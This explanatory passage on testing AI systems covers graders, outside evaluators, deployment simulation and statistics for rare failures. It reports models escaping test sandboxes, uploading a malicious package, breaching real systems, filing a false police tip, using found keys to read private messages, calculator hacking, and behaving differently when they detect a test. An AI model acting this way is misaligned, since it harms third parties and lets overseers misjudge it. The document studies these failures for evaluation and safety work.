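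People made a similar mistake. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that their targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after rerunning the models from points partway through the incidents with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behavior until it was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing, and conceded that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what it said.

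A grader can also miss a failure because it wasn't given the relevant records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and one of those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

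### Leaked questions and changes of wording

The effect of leaked questions on a score is easy to estimate. If a model would score a without any leaks, and it has memorized the answers to a share f of the questions, its expected score is a + f(1 − a). A model that would score 70 percent without leaks scores 76 percent if it has memorized a fifth of the answers. Six points may be enough to make it look better than an equally capable competitor. The usual check is to write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the score drops. At the clinic, the safest test notes come from visits that took place after the model's training ended.

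Scores also depend on the exact text that a model receives. Claude Mythos Preview had a failure rate of 0.8 percent in one test of recklessness but took destructive actions in 18 to 25 percent of cases in another. The second test was a coding exercise in which the testers wrote the first part of the model's work and the model continued from there. The two tests also differed in other ways, so the wording does not explain the whole gap. But quoting only the first figure would give a very incomplete picture of the model.

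A practical remedy is to test several versions of each important question and report how much the results vary. For the note-writing app, three actors could describe the same allergy. One says "I'm allergic to penicillin," another says "penicillin and I don't get along," and the third mentions a rash from childhood. If the app records the allergy only for the first actor, the difference between the three results matters more than their average score.

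### What outside evaluators can find

Outside evaluators can catch mistakes that a developer's own staff have reasons to overlook. Their findings depend on how much time they have, what they can see and what they may publish. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of deception, offensive cybersecurity, planning for laboratory work and the ability to work alone for long periods. For the later GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly pursuing a goal the developer did not set). Apollo could compare the model with pre-release checkpoints and other recent OpenAI models, which helps show when a behavior first appeared.

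Arrangements made in late 2026 put evaluators inside AI companies for longer, instead of showing them a model shortly before launch. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR the employee-like access it had pledged. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

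OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 cover more organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Four teams with different methods may notice more than one, but an assessor confined to an agreed scope may miss problems just outside it. METR's broader access at Anthropic makes a chance discovery more likely, but the results depend more on the skill of a single team. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

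METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders may be unable to check an evaluation even when the evaluators had inside access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning.

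Still, access allowed METR to compare Anthropic's public claims with what it wrote internally. In August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Without access, nobody outside the company could have discovered that the public statement was technically defensible but rather misleading.

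Redactions do less damage when evaluators describe what they left out. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns an Anthropic risk report, lists the private evidence the reviewers used, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers also try to mark each conclusion that depends on nonpublic evidence, so that readers can at least tell which conclusions they must take on trust.

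### Recording the uncertainty

A single score hides several kinds of uncertainty. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress relies partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. METR calculated that Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

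The confidence interval alone would have left out much of this, because it covers only the uncertainty that remains after the analysts have chosen a method, and the choice of method can matter just as much. METR's overall judgment was about two, and it said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The app developer could similarly report the error rate separately for each grader and each way of sampling visits.

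Testers should also state what they are counting. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview found that the model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions (single outputs). But an agent may produce hundreds of outputs in one task. If a task takes 200, and each independently carries a 0.01 percent risk, about 2 percent of tasks will include such an incident. The per-task rate is the relevant one for someone who hands the agent a whole task.

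### When the test itself does harm

A model that can act on the internet can do damage while its developer is still testing it. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was having Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, included a police tip form. The model filled it in, writing that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, though the page contained no description of the killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

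The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." The delay was a failure of the test as well as the model. A grader that checks only whether a model completed its task would count the submitted form as a success.

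The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups into four types: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and said that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it could not complete the task as given.

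The break-ins that Anthropic began disclosing in July were more serious. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that it was not. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. As is normal in such tests, the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's released products, which made the test more dangerous than the products in this respect.

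Anthropic's other checks before release had not revealed misbehavior this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and was impossible to solve within the permitted limits. Real work often presents similar conditions, which is a reason to make tests realistic. A model tested only on clear, solvable exercises may pass them all and then behave badly when it gets stuck.

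Containing a test makes it safer but can also make it less realistic, and a model that recognizes it as a test may behave differently. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 situation as a closed simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent. However, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the results don't show how they would behave on the real internet.

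Most developers, or at least those whose tests went wrong, have recently moved toward containment. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. The UK institute deliberately allowed internet access in the exercise with nine bad runs out of 43, and no longer does so as standard. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This prevents harm, but testers never see what the model would have done next. Anthropic also reviewed recent tests and found several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the test environment. Testers should therefore try to break out of the environment themselves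 before they put a model in it.

Often only part of a test has to be real. Testers can use copied web pages, forms that don't send data anywhere and simulated payments, while keeping the instructions and obstacles as awkward as in ordinary work. Copies go out of date and lack some of the oddities of live sites, so testers may still need a few supervised runs on live sites, with the owner's permission and a person approving anything irreversible. The app developer can send its test notes to a duplicate of the clinic's records system, filled with fictional patients, because a specialist who read a test note in a real patient's file might treat that patient for an illness an actor had made up.

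## Replaying past conversations to predict behavior after release

A developer can make a test realistic without connecting it to live systems by reusing past conversations. The developer takes real conversations with an older model, removes the older model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. If the new model misbehaves in 20 of 100,000 replies, the developer predicts that it will misbehave about that often after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this method deployment simulation. They work at OpenAI and tested the method on its models, but they report the failed predictions as well as the successful ones.

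Because the replayed conversations are a random sample, they can show how often a model fails in ordinary use, which red-teamers' hand-picked prompts cannot. They may also reveal problems that no tester has thought of.

### The five steps

1. **Sample past conversations.** The developer picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keeps each conversation up to that message.
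2. **Regenerate the next reply.** The new model answers each message in a setup as close as possible to the real product.
3. **Search for new misbehavior.** An automated audit looks through the replies for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the developer's list.
4. **Estimate rates.** The developer adds any new kinds to the list, fixes the grading instructions for each kind and counts how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
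5. **Check the forecast after release.** The developer applies the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model and reports how far off the forecast was.

The clinic's app developer could do much the same whenever the model's supplier announces an update. With the patients' permission, it could run last month's visits through the new version and count the invented allergies before doctors see any of its notes.

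The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, because the user's next message responded to the old model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

### How well the forecasts did

The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, stripped of identifying information. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer. Williams and colleagues made forecasts for the last three releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Some involved forbidden content, such as help with violent crime, and others involved dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies.

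The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore could not have influenced the GPT-5.4 forecasts, but the main results do not come from forecasts made before release. The March forecasts had no statistically clear advantage over either of the simpler methods used for comparison. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered and does not mention the revision.

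One of the two simpler methods uses prompts chosen for their difficulty from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI already relied on these prompts for its system cards and launch decisions. This method predicts that misbehavior will rise if a new model fails on more of the prompts than the old one did. The other method assumes that each rate of misbehavior will not change.

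Simulation was better than the difficult prompts at predicting the direction of large changes. In the 13 comparable cases where the real rate rose or fell at least 1.5-fold, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92 percent) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54 percent). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model had failed on any of those prompts, so they provided no basis for a prediction. The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

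The forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. A few were much worse. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
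| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was a real success, since the rate had tripled and the simulation came within 5 percent of it. But overall, simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. The team had committed in advance to scoring each forecast p by how surprising it made the outcome:

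score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Here K is the number of misbehaving replies among the N that the team sampled, and a lower score is better. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The scoring rule gives the most weight to common kinds of misbehavior, and the poor forecast for fabricated facts worsened simulation's average the most. Without that category, simulation would have had the better average.

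Williams and colleagues note that simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. They suggest that the simulation has a fixed bias, which matters most when there is little real change to detect. This explanation is reasonable but not much help before a release, because the developer does not yet know which rates will change.

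Simulation estimated rates better than the difficult prompts did in 6 of 9 categories, and the difference in average score was barely statistically significant. However, the team corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes, and says this result should not count as confirmation.

### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model would use its browser tool to do a calculation while acting as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking and class it as a form of reward hacking. The arithmetic may well be right, but users who think the answer comes from a search may trust it for the wrong reason.

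Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misbehavior that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT conversations from these releases. The team's audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations found it, so the method could have revealed it before release. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, the behavior was fairly common, and the team already knew about it.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given 11.0, which is also too low but much closer. The rate tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but a developer who trusted the simulation would have thought the problem was almost solved.

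To find out what went wrong, the team split the error into two parts. Let r(5.4→5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers messages from GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) the rate when it answers messages from its own, and r(5.4) the rate in real use. Then

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor on the right measures the effect of using conversations from an older model. The second compares the same model's simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversation, so any difference must come mainly from the simulated environment. The two factors can offset each other, for instance if one doubles the estimate and the other halves it.

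Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the model ran on different software from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this, but only forecasts for later models can show how much the fix helps.

The older conversations mattered less, perhaps because people did not start using ChatGPT very differently within a few months. The rate of a typical misbehavior varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those months, so not all of the variation came from users. The team now thinks it should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

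### Can the model tell that it is a test?

Simulated conversations also look much less like tests than traditional tests do. Williams and colleagues gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 complete records of the model's work and had them judge which records came from tests. The copies labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of runs from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1 percent of simulated ones. The giveaways were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. The real conversations they mislabeled were largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

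The team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. This appeared in 62 to 76 percent of runs in tests of whether the model behaves as its developer intends, but in only 0.12 percent of real conversations. Explicit statements that such a test was taking place appeared in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of those test runs and 0.018 percent of real conversations. On all three measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

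None of this proves that the traditional tests gave wrong results. The detector had the full record and a direct question, while the model that took the test had neither. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) makes this objection to any measurement that asks a model whether it is in a test, because the answer does not show whether the model noticed while it was working. Even a model that does notice may behave the same way, since it has no obvious reason to solve an equation differently in an exam.

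To show that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior, researchers have to alter that awareness while keeping the task the same. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarizes several attempts. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues added or removed thoughts about being tested in models' written reasoning, which changed the rate of covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem changed models' internal activity directly, a method called steering. This also changed safety-relevant behavior, but the size and even the direction of the effect differed between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also finds that recognizing a test measurably affects the safety of open models. However, its six measures of awareness were barely correlated, so a model that scores high on one may score low on another.

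If a model does not mention being tested, that is also weak evidence that it has not noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked inside six open-weight models for a pattern of activity that separates test prompts from real ones. In every model, the pattern in at least one layer correctly distinguished the two in more than 70 percent of pairs of one test prompt and one real prompt. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and how strong the pattern was on a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The test prompts came from standard benchmarks and the real ones from chats, so the pattern may partly reflect differences in style. But strengthening it in four of the models could make them mention being tested more often, which suggests that it is related to awareness.

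Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) conclude in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some tests of this kind. Models that mention being tested often behave more safely, which would make them look safer than they are. But a model that thinks nothing is real may also do things it would otherwise avoid. The Claude models that broke into real computer systems had written that their targets were simulated.

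OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two outside evaluations that were hard to interpret, partly because the model often considered that it might be in a test. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute gave it difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this influenced its actions. By contrast, Astra behaved well in Apollo Research's tests of deception and sabotage, but it mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo also had only three days, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were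 not substantial evidence either way.

### Simulating tools

Replaying a chat is fairly easy because everything the model needs is in the text. Replaying the work of an agent that writes software is harder because the agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and websites that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

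Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. The simulator could look up what the tools had returned in the original task, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of online services. If the new model ran the same command as the old one, it could get the same result, including any error message.

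To check how realistic the simulations were, the team showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of each task and asked it to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6 percent of the time without the four aids and 49.5 percent of the time with them, which is close to chance. That is a strong result, though a more capable judge might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. The team also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks and found rates of misbehavior similar to the real ones.

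OpenAI later used the method to test GPT-6 Astra before release. It ran Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks. Monitoring software flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged run, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking the user.

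This simulation was less convincing than the earlier ones. A judge picked Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6 percent of the time. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original tasks, so Astra might have looked safer partly because it noticed the test more often. OpenAI checked this by leaving out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned being tested, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because models can recognize a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI also found that Astra had more control than Sol over what its written reasoning reveals.

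### Public conversations for outside testers

Outside testers cannot normally see a company's private conversations, but they can use public ones. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, in which people used older ChatGPT models for free in return for letting researchers publish the text. Williams and colleagues had three of the GPT-5 models answer messages from 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with real use. The forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 percent of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50 percent.

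In a companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, team members Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that WildChat also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the old conversations contain no calculator hacking for the model to copy. When they repeated the grading without the models' written reasoning, which outsiders rarely get, the average error for dishonest and similar behavior rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

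WildChat is much less useful for predicting misbehavior linked to tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work. Errors in the six categories of this kind were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting.

Because the data are public, anyone can use them to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four developers, with an OpenAI model as the judge. Their ranking agreed almost perfectly with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, on the 11 models that both covered. They are unsure why. Ordinary chats may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary failures. They also concede that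 their judge may have favored OpenAI's models.

Outsiders who use WildChat still need the developer to give them access to the new model before its release. They also need the developer to publish the real rates afterward so they can check their forecasts.

### What past conversations leave out

A replay can reveal only problems that arise in conversations people have already had. If a new model can operate the clinic's records tool and earlier models could not, last year's conversations will contain no requests to do so, because nobody would have bothered to ask. New kinds of users would also bring new requests. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from four fairly similar models and do not show that the method would still work after a large jump in capability. OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so rare disasters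 require other methods.

The main study also excluded business accounts, Codex, conversations with attached files, "temporary" chats and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It left out companies that use the models through OpenAI's programming interface, as the clinic's app developer would if it built on one of them. The forecasts may therefore be wrong for a product like the app, even if they are right for ChatGPT. The Codex simulations fill only part of this gap, because they used tasks from OpenAI's own staff, who probably work differently from its customers.

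The app developer can do some of the missing testing itself by replaying the clinic's past visits, but each replay ends when the model finishes its note, before the doctor checks it or a specialist reads it.

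## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

OpenAI expects replayed conversations to measure failures as rare as about one in 200,000 messages, but a failure that rare would still happen 5,000 times in a product that handles a billion messages. Developers therefore have to reason about failures that never appeared in their tests. The number of tests run without a failure gives a rough upper limit on how common such failures can be. Developers can often make a better estimate if they also use what they know about the system's design, or measure how close it came to failing.

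### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n clean tests, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. After n tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

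Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95 percent confidence in the bound means that if the true rate were above it, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. This is different from a 95 percent probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on how plausible a high rate was before testing.

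| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures allowed in a million uses | Failures allowed in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 | 30,000 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 0.03 | 30 |

A developer who runs 100,000 test conversations without a failure can expect at most about 30 failures in a million uses, which may be tolerable. Over a billion uses, that limit rises to about 30,000. Keeping it at 30 would take 100 million test conversations without a failure. These are upper limits, and the true number of failures may be far lower or even zero.

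Even large tests usually miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million uses, the chance that a million tests all miss it is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 90 percent. A billion uses would produce the failure about 100 times.

The clinic's app developer wants to show that at most one note in a thousand omits or invents an allergy, which takes 3,000 clean notes. If one note contains an error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 4,700 notes to support the same claim. It should choose the number of notes and the number of permitted errors in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good may have just waited for a lucky run. An app that meets the claim can still fail the test. If its true error rate is one in 2,000, half the claimed maximum, it has only a 22 percent chance of producing 3,000 clean notes.

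### What the rule takes for granted

The rule of three holds only if the tests are independent, reflect real use and reveal every failure. Tests rarely meet all of these conditions.

If actors read 30 scripts 100 times each, the developer gets 3,000 notes but may have little more evidence than 30 independent visits would provide. Thirty clean tests give an upper bound of 10 percent on the failure rate. In real use, too, independence is at best an approximation. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a vehicle's successive decisions may depend on one another.

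The actors may also speak more clearly than patients do. However many tests the system passes in a quiet studio, the results can't establish an upper limit on its failure rate in a noisy waiting room.

If the grader catches a share s of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(s × n). With a grader that catches 80 percent of bad notes, the app developer needs 3,750 clean notes instead of 3,000. In a test of 100 million conversations, one false alarm per 1,000 would mean rechecking 100,000 conversations.

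The records should also show how the system failed. Salako and Muhammad studied software that decides whether to intervene when an autonomous vehicle may be in danger. The software can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. They found that when the records show only that a failure occurred, and not which kind, even calculations designed to be cautious can make the software look more reliable than it is. The app developer should therefore count omitted and invented allergies separately.

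### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem decades before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an aircraft system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testers would wait more than a million years on average to see one copy fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

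Large aircraft fleets need a very low failure rate because they fly so many hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation for a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this limit would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

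Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should conclude if it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is only a 50:50 chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. An observer who wants the same odds for a billion hours must first watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

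Fixing each fault as it appears makes software better, but the gains shrink. Littlewood and Strigini give data from testing a command and control system. At the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so later faults take longer to find and matter less. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for one experimental program and found that the program would meet the aircraft requirement only after 23 fixes. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

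Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million inputs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that one reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. The same applies to the clinic's app and the doctor who checks its notes. If the app omits one allergy in 1,000 and doctors overlook one omission in 100, one allergy in 100,000 will be lost, provided the two failures are independent. The true rate may be much higher, because a patient who mumbles is hard for both the app and the doctor to understand.

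*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the argument to autonomous cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they have no higher death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. To show that the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

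More common harms are much easier to rule out. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers, and the fleet could cover that distance in two months. Developers can therefore learn a lot about frequent failures before release, even if they learn almost nothing about the rarest.

Much of the evidence about driverless cars has come from trips with paying passengers. When Waymo opened its robotaxi service in Phoenix in 2020, it had driven only a little over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads, according to Zhao and colleagues. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, has since compared Waymo's record with that of human drivers, after laborious adjustments for differences in how companies and people report crashes. It counted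 20.9 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2024 alone. But other companies don't have to report their mileage, and without it nobody can calculate how often their cars crash.

### Prior evidence, simulation and design

Testers can manage with fewer tests if they already have good reasons to trust the system. Zhao and colleagues worked out how much this helps under cautious assumptions. Let ε be the failure rate that the engineers aimed for and θ the confidence, before road testing, that they achieved it. The testers want to reach confidence c that the true rate is no higher than p. In the worst case that fits these beliefs, the car either just meets the engineers' goal or is just worse than p. If no failures occur, the number of miles needed is about

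n ≈ ln[((1 − θ)/θ) × (c/(1 − c))] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of it. With 90 percent prior confidence, 69 million miles without a death raise confidence to 95 percent, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With 10 percent prior confidence, it takes 476 million miles. With 50 percent, it takes about 273 million, almost exactly what the rule of three requires. "Confidence" here means the probability that the claim is true given the evidence, which is slightly different from its meaning in the rule of three.

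This saving depends on the car causing no deaths. For a target of 4.1 deaths per billion miles, a car that has caused one death would need about 3.9 billion miles under the same cautious method, even with 90 percent prior confidence. A standard calculation that gives little weight to prior beliefs would require about 1.2 billion.

It also depends on the car staying the same. Suppose a car has completed its 69 million miles and then gets an update that its developer is 99 percent sure has not made it less safe. Because of the remaining 1 percent of doubt, the car must drive another 19 million miles without a failure. If the developer is only 80 percent sure, the new version needs 170 million, more than twice the original 69 million.

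The result therefore depends on where the prior confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues would base it on simulations and on simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these more thoroughly than a machine-learning model. Littlewood and Strigini are more doubtful. If a way of building software has succeeded in all of n past projects, and nothing else is known about it, they estimate the chance that it will succeed again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes would give 92 percent, which is close to what Zhao and colleagues assume. But a success here means a product that reached the extreme reliability required, and few organizations have ten products with enough years of use to prove that. Prior evidence is useful for moderate targets, but for extreme ones, gathering it often involves the same difficulty of proving that failures are very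 rare.

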